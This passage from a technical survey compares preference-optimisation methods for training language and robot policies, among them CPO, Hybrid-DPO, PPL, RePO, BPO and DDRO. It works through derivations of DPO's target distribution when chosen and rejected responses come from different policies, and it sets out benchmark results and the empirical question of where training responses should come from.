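| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO did much better from the same bad start, so an extra margin seems to help a model improve on a poor reference. But CPO still did worse than with an unspoiled reference, where it scored 34.0% under the same judge. The experiment cannot show how much of the damage came from the reference, because the model being trained began with the same faults and the clean data shrank as the spoiled share grew. In the main comparison, with a normal reference and a different judge, CPO led DPO by only 26.6% to 25.1%.

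CPO's formula sets the extra margin to γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)), where γ is a constant. Taken literally, the formula gives a margin of about 10⁶⁵γ for a response with a log-probability of −150, and every pair would keep its full weight throughout training. The trained version used γ = 0.25, so it presumably used probabilities on another scale, such as averages per token.

Yuan and colleagues make a smaller change with Hybrid-DPO, which replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. (They also call it HyPO, but it is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues.) In a controlled comparison on Llama 3 8B, the share of test pairs in which the trained model made the preferred response more likely rose from 55.9% with DPO to 60.4% with Hybrid-DPO. Hybrid-DPO's answers won 55.9% of comparisons against DPO's.

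The full version adds a better reference model, already trained on preferences, and a fixed extra margin of 10. Averaged over two Llama 3 models and two versions of the AlpacaEval win rate, it scored 8.9 points above DPO. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to negative margins accounts for about half of the full version's lead. Adding back only the better reference raised the lead by 2.7 points.

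That last gain agrees with an earlier finding by Liu and others (2024), as reported by Yuan and colleagues, that DPO's results are sensitive to the choice of reference and improve with a stronger or better-matched one. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3 8B, updating the reference during training raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 24.3% to 31.8%. SimPO, which has no reference, reached 30.7%. The responses in UltraFeedback came from a pool of other models, so these differences do not come from using a reference that wrote the data.

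Yuan and colleagues also note that some labels are wrong, so when the reference gives the rejected response a higher probability, that response may be the better one. Hybrid-DPO trains harder on those pairs than DPO does, which can amplify the labelling error. When Yang and colleagues tried the same replacement of negative margins as a baseline on Llama 3 8B Instruct, it scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, about ten points below CPO.

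## Does telling the objective who wrote each response help?

Two papers test labels that identify which policy wrote each response, and both report large gains over losses that don't use them. Much of the gain remains when the researchers remove the labels. Real labels seem to help mainly when several policies produced the data, and even then they may help for reasons that have little to do with how judges think.

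### Robot arms with one writer or two

Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a simulation benchmark in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons or picks objects out of a bin. For each task, they recorded a policy that succeeded about half the time. They made a mixed dataset by adding recordings of a policy that succeeded 20% of the time. The dense version of each dataset compares every pair of segments, and the sparse version uses each segment in only one comparison.

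PPL was compared with three other methods. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) uses the same preferences but no policy labels, P-IQL first learns a reward function, and plain imitation copies the preferred segments. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks. Each task's score is the best average that four training runs reached.

| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
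| One policy, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| One policy, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
| Two policies, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Two policies, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL had the highest success rate in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, P-IQL in nine and imitation in one. PPL beat CPL in 22. On the mixed sparse data, PPL succeeded 83.8% of the time at Bin Picking, compared with 48.0% for P-IQL and 18.0% for CPL. At Door Open it succeeded only 34.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for P-IQL. Cho and colleagues note that PPL still earned the highest return on Door Open, so the task's hand-written reward may partly explain the low success rate.

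PPL led CPL by 17 to 21 points when a single policy had produced all the data. Confusion between policies can't arise with one policy, so it can explain only the extra five or six points in PPL's lead on the mixed data. A label could still help with a single policy by correcting CPL's assumption that an optimal policy takes over after each action.

### Replacing the labels with guesses

If nobody knows which policy produced a segment, PPL can use a pseudo-label, which treats the segment as coming from a deterministic policy that always takes the recorded actions. This adds no information about the real policy, and it reduces the score to a weighted sum of the log-probabilities that CPL already uses. The weight is 1 at the first step and rises to 2 over the next L steps, where L is the length of PPL's look-ahead. After those steps, the loss is the same as CPL's with β doubled.

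On the one-policy data, PPL did only slightly worse with pseudo-labels than with real ones, so most of its lead over CPL there must come from something other than knowing the policy. It would have been natural to compare PPL with CPL at a larger β, but both methods used β = 0.1. On the mixed data, Cho and colleagues report a substantial gap between real labels and pseudo-labels, which is the best evidence that the labels themselves matter.

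Real labels could help there simply by reducing noise, because the researchers added random noise to the robot's actions when they recorded the data. If the loss uses the full KL divergence, a label supplies the policy's whole distribution over actions in each state, which is a steadier target than one noisy action.

### How the labels and the baseline affect the result

Cho and colleagues used a simulated judge that ranked segments by estimated regret. This favours CPL and PPL over P-IQL, which assumes that judges compare rewards.

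Whether the judge gives PPL an advantage over CPL is less clear. The paper describes one critic, a network that estimates values, taken from an expert policy that always succeeds. Such a critic estimates optimal advantages, which are the same whichever policy produced the segment. A judge that used them would satisfy CPL's assumption instead of PPL's, so a better model of the judge could not explain PPL's lead.

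CPL also performed unusually badly in these experiments, doing worse than imitation in 21 of the 24 combinations. On the datasets that Hejna and colleagues had built for CPL, PPL averaged 65% and CPL 64% with dense data, and 63% and 62% with sparse data. CPL's success rate at Bin Picking was 76.0% on the original dense data but 22.7% on the new one-policy version.

Unlike the original datasets, the new ones include the steps after the robot has succeeded, and their preference labels may be noisier. The settings also differed. Cho and colleagues list dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, at 0.25 for the CPL reproduction and zero otherwise. PPL performed better than CPL under the new conditions, but the experiments don't show which of the changes lowered CPL's performance.

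### Language models with recorded probabilities

Kim and colleagues tested regret-based preference optimisation (RePO) on text. (*RePO* (2025) describes an unrelated method with the same name.) For the chat data, four Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each answered 16,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the researchers recorded the probability of every token. GPT-5-mini scored the responses, and each pair contained the highest-scoring response and a random one of the other three. For the mathematics data, a single Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each pair contained a correct solution and an incorrect one.

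They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on each dataset. One baseline was Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from individual responses marked good or bad and uses no policy labels. The label-free version of RePO treats each response as if it came from a policy that always writes exactly that text. The table gives win rates on two chat benchmarks (length-adjusted for AlpacaEval 2) and accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

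| Model and benchmark | DPO | KTO | RePO | RePO without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 | 35.0 |
| 1.7B, Arena-Hard | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 | 26.6 |
| 1.7B, GSM8K | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| 1.7B, MATH | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 54.8 |
| 4B, AlpacaEval 2 | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 51.7 |
| 4B, Arena-Hard | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 | 59.9 |
| 4B, GSM8K | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
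| 4B, MATH | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 | 65.7 |

RePO beat DPO in every row, but KTO led on Arena-Hard at both sizes and on MATH at the larger size. Kim and colleagues also sampled answers with five random seeds on five mathematics benchmarks. Averaged over the seeds, KTO beat both versions of RePO in seven of the ten comparisons. KTO doesn't use policy labels, so good results on these data don't require them.

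Without the labels, RePO also kept at least about 85% of its gain over DPO on the two chat benchmarks. In the main mathematics results, which cover the same five benchmarks, the label-free version beat the labelled one in seven of ten comparisons. Real labels added 1.7 and 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where four models had written the responses. This agrees with the robot results, although the paper doesn't report how much the chat scores vary between training runs.

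The mathematics comparison with DPO is less reliable. Kim and colleagues tuned only the two versions of RePO on these data, and gave them a learning rate ten times that of the other methods. DPO's score for the 4B model on MATH also differs within the paper, from 56.7% in the main results to 63.7% in a later experiment. The later score would cut RePO's lead from 8.9 points to 1.8.

That later experiment tested whether RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions. The researchers added about 30,000 pairs to DPO's training data, each preferring a correct solution to a copy of itself with the final 16 to 80 tokens removed. With DPO, the 1.7B model's GSM8K score rose from 72.6% to 77.7%, while with RePO it stayed near 80% with or without such pairs. They conclude that RePO already has the preference DPO had to learn. But in the main results DPO scored 77.3% without the extra pairs, so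 they may have helped very little.

### What else the extra term could be doing

Without labels, the score that RePO gives to token t of a response with T tokens is, leaving out the factor β,

log( π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ) + average of log π over tokens t + 1 to T,

where each probability depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The second part measures how likely the trained model is to write the rest of the response. It contains nothing about the policy that wrote it.

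Adding up these scores gives log π an average weight of just under 2 in the whole response, while log π_ref keeps a weight of 1. Ignoring the heavier weights on later tokens, the result is what DPO's derivation would give if the RLHF objective also had an entropy bonus of weight β. The best policy is then proportional to

√π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / (2β) ),

so the reference has less influence than in DPO. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) showed in *SimPO* that a method with no reference at all could beat DPO, and RePO's gain may partly have the same source. This would be a change in regularisation, with no need for a new account of how people judge.

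Lambert describes SimPO as a small change to DPO that averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens instead of adding them up. SimPO also requires a fixed margin between the two responses. RePO's loss instead takes an average at every position and adds these averages up. If every token has a log-probability of −0.5, SimPO gives a 200-token response and a 300-token response the same score, while RePO's extra term is about 50 lower for the longer one.

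Recorded probabilities offset this effect of length. They are constants in RePO's loss, so they act like SimPO's margin, but with a separate value for each pair. In the example, if the model that wrote the responses gave each token a log-probability of −0.4, the difference between the extra terms would shrink from 50 to 10. With β = 1, the value used for RePO, a difference of 50 at the start of training would give a pair almost full weight if judges preferred the longer response and almost none if they preferred the shorter one. If the code follows the printed formula, real labels may help just by evening out these weights.

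The experiments don't include SimPO or length-normalised DPO, a variant that *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes alongside standard DPO. They include DPO with an added fine-tuning term, which scored below plain DPO on AlpacaEval 2 at both sizes, so extra imitation of good responses is not enough to explain RePO's gain.

Weighted preference optimisation (WPO) shows that an off-policy correction can work even when its justification doesn't hold. To imitate on-policy training, WPO weights DPO's pairs by how likely the current policy is to write the responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that these weights are correct only if the SFT model gives every response the same probability. WPO still consistently improved on DPO in that paper's experiments.

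### Independent tests

No independent group appears to have repeated either comparison, and the PPL and RePO papers share authors. In the closest outside work, *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots from preferences. They count PPL among the methods that struggle when preferences are scarce, which they attribute to these methods' lack of a reward model. They treat the source of the segments as unknown, so their work doesn't test policy labels.

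### Getting the labels

Policy labels are easy to obtain when a developer runs the behaviour policies itself. In online training, the learner can record its own probabilities as it acts. Cho and colleagues found that in this setting PPL roughly matched PEBBLE, an established reward-learning method, with 8.8% as many parameters.

Existing datasets are harder to label. Developers can't get real labels for GPT-4's responses in UltraFeedback or for text that people wrote. According to *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), one advantage of DPO is that it doesn't rely on how the responses were generated. PPL and RePO lose this advantage unless they use pseudo-labels.

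Recorded probabilities may also be unusable for a different model. Models from different families often split text into different tokens, so a probability that Qwen assigned to one token may have no counterpart in Llama. Kim and colleagues therefore used the label-free version to train Llama models on Qwen's solutions. Llama 3.1 8B Base scored 62.2% on GSM8K when trained this way, against 61.6% with KTO and 44.5% with DPO. For the Instruct model, the same method raised the MATH score from 42.2% to 46.5% but lowered the GSM8K score from 82.0% to 80.4%.

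Sampling settings complicate the record further, because the behaviour policy is the model together with those settings. The Qwen models wrote the chat responses at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens even more likely. If a model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it writes the first one 64% of the time at that temperature. A developer who stored the original 0.6 would record a slightly different policy from the one that wrote the responses.

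Calculating regret exactly would take far more computation than storing probabilities. For a 300-token response, the behaviour policy would have to generate several new continuations from each of 299 positions to give a reliable average. The single-sample shortcut in PPL and RePO avoids this extra computation but makes the estimate noisy.

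## What does DPO learn when chosen and rejected responses come from different policies?

When one policy writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, DPO learns to tell the two policies apart. The trained model favours whatever the first policy writes more often than the second does, whether or not anyone values it. In the Olmo 3 data described earlier, for example, the label only records whether the larger or the smaller Qwen model wrote the text.

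### The best classifier

Suppose that, given a prompt, policy p_w writes the chosen response and policy p_l independently writes the rejected one. The behaviour policy μ is then an even mixture of p_w and p_l.

Suppose a pair contains the responses A and B. Either p_w wrote A and p_l wrote B, which has probability p_w(A) p_l(B), or p_w wrote B and p_l wrote A, which has probability p_w(B) p_l(A). The probability that A is the chosen response is therefore

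p_w(A) p_l(B) / ( p_w(A) p_l(B) + p_w(B) p_l(A) ) = σ( log( p_w(A)/p_l(A) ) − log( p_w(B)/p_l(B) ) ).

No classifier that sees only the two texts can improve on this probability. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives it for the case where p_w is the reference policy. The probability has the form of a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is log(p_w/p_l), so the Bradley–Terry assumption holds without any theory of how people judge.

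DPO fits the same kind of model with implicit rewards as scores. A lemma in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) gives the minimum. For positive a and b, the sum

a log(1 + e^(−t)) + b log(1 + e^t)

is smallest when t = log(a/b). Here a and b are the probabilities of the two ways to produce the pair, and t is the gap between the implicit rewards of A and B. At the minimum, β log(π/π_ref) equals log(p_w/p_l) plus a constant, so DPO's target is

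π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) ( p_w(y)/p_l(y) )^(1/β).

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach this formula by differentiating the loss directly. They also show that the same policy minimises

KL(π ‖ p_w) − KL(π ‖ p_l) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

so DPO pulls the model towards the chosen policy and the reference, and pushes it away from the rejected policy.

### A ratio of policies, not a mixture

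Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with

- π_ref = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2),
- p_w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1),
- p_l = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4).

The ratios p_w/p_l are 2, 1 and 0.25. When β is 1, multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 1, 0.3 and 0.05. Dividing these by their sum, 1.35, gives DPO's target. When β is 0.1, each ratio is first raised to the tenth power, so A's ratio rises from 2 to 1,024.

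| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of p_w and p_l | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| Copy of p_w | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.741 | 0.222 | 0.037 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.9994 | 0.0006 | below 10⁻⁹ |

A mixture of policies, such as the one that minimises the regret-based objective discussed earlier, never gives a response a probability above the highest one among its components. None of the three policies here gives A more than 0.6, but DPO's target gives it 0.741 at β = 1 and almost 1 at β = 0.1.

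A ratio also differs from a mixture in how it treats responses that only one of the two policies generates. A mixture would give all of them some probability. If p_l sometimes generates a response that p_w never does, DPO's target gives it zero probability, however common it is under the reference. If p_w sometimes generates a response that p_l never does, its score is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the trained policy shifts more probability to it.

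The example also shows why chosen responses can lose probability in DPO. B makes up 30% of the chosen responses, but its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.222. DPO lowers the probability of every response whose ratio is below the average under the reference policy, and B's ratio is 1 while the average is 1.35.

A response with a low score can also remain the most likely one, as in the earlier example where the weak writer was the reference. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that DPO's predictions compare the ratios of the policy's probabilities to the reference's, not the policy's probabilities themselves.

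### Whatever separates the sources earns reward

The score log(p_w/p_l) measures how much more likely a response is under p_w, the policy that generated the chosen responses, than under p_l, the policy that generated the rejected ones. The score tracks quality only to the extent that the two policies differ in quality and nothing else.

Suppose the larger model opens 60% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the smaller model 20%, and both are correct 90% of the time regardless of the opening. DPO then rewards the opening but not correctness, because only the opening helps to distinguish the two models' answers. If the reference model uses the opening 30% of the time, also regardless of correctness, DPO's target uses it 72% of the time at β = 1 and practically always at β = 0.1. If the smaller model were also more concise, DPO would penalise concision, even if users preferred concise answers.

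Differences between sources add up over a long response. If each token of a 200-token response is on average 0.1 nats more likely under p_w than under p_l, the total score is 20 nats, and a classifier can identify the source almost with certainty. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives a log-ratio of 200 between the target and the reference. Training stops long before the model reaches that target, so the result depends on which differences the model learns first.

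### When one source is the model itself

In some datasets, one of the two sources is the reference policy or the model being trained. If the reference policy writes the rejected responses and β is 1, π_ref cancels and the target is exactly p_w. Pan and colleagues use this case to argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. With a smaller β, however, the target overshoots p_w. In the example, with rejected responses from π_ref and β = 0.1, the target is about (0.912, 0.088, 0.0001), compared with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for p_w. Whether this overshoot improves the model depends on whether the differences between the two sources still track quality beyond the level of p_w.

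If the current model writes new rejected responses throughout training, the target moves with it. As the model approaches p_w, its responses become harder to tell from the chosen ones. Setting p_l equal to π in the formula gives a resting point:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)) · p_w(y)^(1/(1+β)).

At β = 0.1 this is about (0.592, 0.301, 0.107), close to p_w. Pan and colleagues prove a related result, that for small β the gradient is approximately that of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty.

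In each round of self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the chosen responses come from human data and the rejected ones from the latest model, which is also the reference. If the model already matches the human data, it stays there. Otherwise, training a round to the minimum of its loss multiplies the model's error in log-probability by 1 − 1/β, up to a constant for each prompt. At β = 0.1 the factor is −9. Starting from π_ref in the example, the first round overshoots to (0.912, 0.088, 0.0001), and the second puts nearly all the probability on C. Real training stops well short of the minimum, so the swings would be smaller. *SPACE* (2025) describes unstable convergence as a known problem with SPIN, and addresses it with a loss that treats human and model-written responses separately. The loss is based on noise-contrastive estimation, which learns a distribution by distinguishing its samples from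 artificial ones.

### The differential-information account

Won and colleagues study the opposite arrangement, where π_ref writes the chosen responses and some policy π_l writes the rejected ones. They justify treating π_ref as the source of the chosen responses on the grounds that the reference model is commonly fine-tuned on them. They define the differential information distribution between any two policies as the ratio of the policies' probabilities, normalised to add up to 1. This distribution describes the information that would turn one policy into the other by Bayes' rule.

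Suppose the developer wants to reach a target policy π*. The condition in Won and colleagues' theorem is

π_ref(y)/π_l(y) ∝ ( π*(y)/π_ref(y) )^β.

The step from the rejected policy to the reference must have the same shape as the step from the reference to the target π*, apart from the exponent β. The paper proves that, under this condition, fitting the labels recovers π* only when the reward has DPO's form, β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant.

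Setting p_w = π_ref in the two-source formula gives the same condition. Any π_l that can write every response satisfies it for some π*, namely the policy that DPO finds. The condition is therefore demanding only if the developer has chosen π* in advance. In that case the rejected responses should come from

π_l(y) ∝ π_ref(y) ( π_ref(y)/π*(y) )^β.

To move π_ref in the example to the target (0.741, 0.222, 0.037), π_l must be about (0.185, 0.222, 0.593) at β = 1 but (0.468, 0.301, 0.231) at β = 0.1. So when β is small, as it usually is, the ideal policy for generating rejected responses is only slightly worse than the policy that generates chosen ones. Won and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from this ideal policy requires knowing π*.

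They also link the condition to an assumption behind several other methods, that better policies have larger gaps in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses. For any single pair, some β makes this ordering satisfy the condition, but the same β may not work for every pair. For example, two pairs could have gaps of 1 and 2 in the first step and 1 and 10 in the second, which preserves the order but not the proportions.

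The synthetic test used policies over a fixed set of options. The reference policy had random scores, the target was a sharper or flatter version of it, and the rejected policy was set so that the condition held with β = 1. DPO converged to the target and came closer to it than four other preference objectives, including SimPO. Since the data met the condition by construction, this confirms the algebra but can't show whether real datasets meet the condition.

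Won and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two real datasets, UltraFeedback and another instruction dataset, using either β log(π/π_ref) or β log π as the reward. The model trained with π_ref in the reward scored higher on a separate reward model. They conclude that such preferences encode the change from the reference to the target, not the target itself. A simpler explanation is that removing π_ref also removes the term that keeps the model near fluent text, which would lower its scores whatever the preferences encode.

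### Why the formula fails when a judge picks the winner

The two-source formula requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent, which they are not when a judge picks them by comparing two draws from the same policy.

Suppose a policy writes A and B equally often, a judge prefers A to B 90% of the time, and the developer discards pairs of identical responses. The winners are then 90% A and the losers 10% A. With a uniform reference and β = 1, putting these two distributions into the formula gives odds of 81 to 1 for A over B. DPO instead matches the judge's 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. The formula is wrong here because it counts each comparison twice, as a win for one response and a loss for the other.

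Keeping the identical pairs, which have no effect on DPO, would change the formula's answer to 5.4 to 1.

For independent draws from one policy, with identical pairs kept, the winner and loser are independent only if the judge always tosses a coin. Independence would require the probability that y beats y′ to be a product a(y) b(y′). Two identical responses each win half the time, so b(y) must be 1/(2a(y)). The probabilities that y beats y′ and that y′ beats y would then add up to

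½ ( a(y)/a(y′) + a(y′)/a(y) ),

which equals 1 only if a(y) = a(y′). Every comparison would therefore be even.

Pan and colleagues begin with a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model, then assume "for simplicity" that the chosen and rejected responses are independent. That assumption itself implies a Bradley–Terry model with log(p_w/p_l) as the score, although they say their formula doesn't rely on Bradley–Terry. For judged pairs in general, Chen and colleagues show that DPO's solution usually has no closed form and is described only by the condition on win rates given earlier.

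Pooling pairs from different model families can break the independence between chosen and rejected responses, even without a judge. If half the pairs come from a large and a small Qwen model and half from a large and a small Llama model, the style of the rejected response reveals which family wrote the chosen one. The formula then holds within each half but not for the combined dataset.

### Preferences as a hidden distribution

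When a judge does supply the labels, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, offer another way to see a distribution behind them. They assume that an annotator has an implicit preference distribution p* and prefers A to B with probability

p*(A) / ( p*(A) + p*(B) ).

Suppose an annotator chooses between two responses in proportion to their probabilities under a distribution p*. This is the Luce choice rule, which is the Bradley–Terry model with log p* as the score. An ideal reward model trained on such comparisons provably learns log p* up to a constant, whichever policy supplied the pairs, as long as every pair can occur. Reward modelling is then density estimation, which means learning a probability distribution from data.

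Under the Luce rule, DPO's target also depends on the reference policy and is proportional to π_ref · p*^(1/β). In the two-source example, the labels look as if they came from an annotator whose p* is proportional to p_w/p_l, or about (0.615, 0.308, 0.077). No policy in the example has this distribution.

The same labels can also be explained by a second account, in which the annotator scores each response by how much it improves on the reference, β log(p*/π_ref). DPO then recovers p* itself, which at β = 1 would be (0.741, 0.222, 0.037). The loss and the trained policy are the same under both accounts, and only the interpretation of p* changes.

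The Luce rule can favour short sentences over long ones, because longer sentences have lower total probabilities. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated an annotator using a language model trained only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. Although this model rarely writes short sentences, the annotator preferred them to long ones 97% of the time. When the researchers adjusted the rule for length, the figure fell to 5%.

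Wrong assumptions about annotators can lead a model to produce responses that nobody wants. In one simulation, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, and the dataset doesn't record who judged each pair. A model trained as if a single annotator had judged every pair learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect with sentences. They labelled 32,768 pairs in two ways, using one model of short sentences and one of long sentences. In the first dataset, one of the two models, picked at random, judged each pair. In the second, a single annotator whose implicit distribution was the average of the two models judged every pair. Training on the first dataset produced many medium-length sentences, which neither annotator favoured, while training on the second produced both short and long sentences, as intended. A mixture of annotators therefore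 differs from one annotator with mixed tastes, even when the underlying distributions are the same. The researchers separated the two annotators without identity labels in the coffee simulation, but not in the language experiment.

### Matching the odds of the label

Several newer objectives are based on density-ratio estimation, which means learning the ratio of two distributions from samples of each. Not all of these objectives estimate the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, so their assumptions about the data differ.

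Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, match the odds of the label for a given pair. If judges prefer B to C 80% of the time, the ratio of losing to winning for B is 0.25. Their method, Bregman preference optimisation (BPO), fits this number with

R = ( π(y_l) π_ref(y_w) / ( π(y_w) π_ref(y_l) ) )^β.

It measures the error with a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function h and its tangent line. The true odds for a pair are unknown, but they drop out of the loss, because the same pair appears with the opposite label exactly as often as the calculation needs. What remains is the average of

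h′(R) R − h(R) − h′(1/R).

One choice of h gives the DPO loss, log(1 + R). Another, h(R) = (R − 1)², gives R² − 2/R plus a constant. Both losses are lowest at R = 0.25 in the example. Kim, Bae and colleagues prove that every valid h leads to the same policy as DPO if the model is flexible enough.

Like DPO, BPO assumes nothing about which policy generated the responses, but it does assume that some policy can reproduce the odds for every pair. If none can, the choice of h also affects which errors matter most. Kim, Bae and colleagues report that, in a dialogue task, their preferred version of BPO had a higher win rate and more varied responses than DPO. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2.

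### Aiming at the preferred distribution itself

Direct density ratio optimisation (DDRO) does compare two distributions of responses. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, use separate collections of preferred and unpreferred responses, with distributions p⁺ and p⁻, and don't need to pair them. They assume that

π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻,

with the same t for every prompt. This would hold if the reference policy wrote all the responses and annotators then marked a share t of them as preferred. It is a much stronger assumption about authorship than DPO makes.

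Under this assumption, the ratio p⁻/p⁺ equals (π_ref/p⁺ − t)/(1 − t). DDRO replaces p⁺ with the trained policy π in this expression and fits the result to the two collections. The fit is exact when π = p⁺. DDRO is thus designed to match the distribution of preferred responses, whereas DPO exaggerates how they differ from the others.

The three-response example satisfies the assumption with t = 2/3, because π_ref is two-thirds p_w and one-third p_l. On these data, DDRO's target is p_w = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), while DPO's target is (0.741, 0.222, 0.037) at β = 1 and puts nearly all the probability on A at β = 0.1.

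The assumption also limits how far π can move. Since p⁻ can't be negative, no response can become more than 1/t times as likely as it was under π_ref. A preferred response from a stronger model can easily require a larger increase if π_ref would almost never have generated it. Higuchi and Suzuki nevertheless trained Pythia and LLaMA models on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from a pool of other models. DDRO roughly matched or slightly beat DPO on five benchmarks, even though it ignored which chosen response was paired with which rejected one.

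Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO converges to p⁺ without assuming any model of how people choose. But their error bound grows as the smallest probability under p⁺ shrinks, so it is too loose to be useful for long text. They also saw gradient spikes in early training runs and reduced them by limiting the effect of large losses, but the proof does not cover this modified loss. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) addresses the instability by using the ratio of p⁺ to a mixture of p⁺ and p⁻. If p⁺ has weight α in the mixture, this ratio can't exceed 1/α, even for responses that p⁻ never produces.

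### Ratios for single tokens

*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies BPO's approach to tokens. At each position, it treats the preference between two responses as a preference between their next tokens, although the text before those tokens usually differs. In one version, the token-level score is Q under the reference policy π_ref, the expected reward if π_ref generates the rest of the response.

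Each prefix s has its own normalising constant Z(s), so when the prefixes differ, the constants don't cancel as they do for whole responses. The formula for the ratio of token probabilities therefore includes a weight Z(s_l)/Z(s_w), where s_w and s_l are the prefixes of the chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen response is already ahead, the weight is below 1, so its next token gets less credit. A small added network estimates log Z. A second version scores tokens by their advantages and replaces the ratio of constants with a difference between KL divergences.

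The method's preference model makes an unstated assumption about which policy generated the responses. The score assumes that π_ref generates the text after a token, but in real data, the chance that the token belongs to the winning response depends on what the behaviour policy μ generated after it.

Even if π_ref wrote every continuation, the token-level model would be only approximate. Suppose that after two competing tokens, the final gap in reward is equally likely to be 4 or −2. The average gap is 1, so the model predicts that the first token's response wins 73% of the time. The actual win probabilities for the two gaps are 98% and 12%, which average 55%. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method produces better alignment and more varied responses than DPO and earlier token-level methods, but those results don't test whether preferences between tokens follow their model.

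## Which sources of responses work best in practice?

No single source works best in every comparison. A model that already writes good responses tends to learn most from pairs of its own responses, while a weaker model learns more from the responses of a varied pool of other models. Pairs of responses from two weak models can also be useful, but the trained model then learns the other differences between them along with the difference in quality.

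### Why developers favoured on-policy data

Iterative DPO trains in rounds, each on newly labelled responses from the current model. Rejection-sampling optimisation, a 2023 method, helped support this approach. It uses a reward model to select responses that resemble draws from the target policy π*, on the grounds that pairs of such responses give the best estimate of π*. In 2024, Tang and others tested several explanations for the advantage of online training, and Tajwar and others studied when on-policy sampling helps.

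Later work has examined which part of the procedure helps, and for which models. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that both 2024 studies overlooked the separate preference model that labels the new responses. They relabelled an Anthropic dialogue dataset with one reward model, which they treated as the true judge, and trained Pythia models on the labels. Iterative DPO still outperformed offline DPO, even though it first fitted its preference model to the same labels that offline DPO used, so its extra responses could not add information about the judge.

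The preference model predicted the judge's probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did, although both started from the same SFT model. Zhang and colleagues therefore built DP3O, an offline method that keeps the original pairs but softens their labels towards the preference model's predictions. If the preference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.88, a loss that uses only this soft label is lowest when the chosen response's implicit reward is about 2 higher than the rejected one's. With a single hard label, no finite gap minimises the loss, as shown in the reward-model derivation.

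| Method (Pythia 2.8B) | New responses | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 63.3% | 0.9 hours |
| DP3O | None | 68.0% | 1.6 hours |
| Iterative DPO | Three rounds | 72.7% | 2.7 hours |

In this test, DP3O closed only about half of the gap, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. It did so without any new responses. The other half could come from better coverage, from responses closer to the trained model, or from further use of the preference model. With larger models trained on UltraFeedback, DP3O beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Mistral 7B and 1.1 for Llama 3 8B.

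On-policy responses also need a reliable judge. When the researchers flipped 45% of the original labels, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11%, compared with 38% for DPO and 40% for DP3O. The preference model had learned from the bad labels and then mislabelled responses in each new round.

### When a model should learn from others first

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's own responses with the responses in UltraFeedback, which other models wrote. Both sets of responses used UltraFeedback prompts, and the preference model PairRM labelled every pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 before and after one round of DPO. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the model's own responses beat those in UltraFeedback.

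| Starting model | Before | After UltraFeedback responses | After its own responses | Own responses preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% | 62% |
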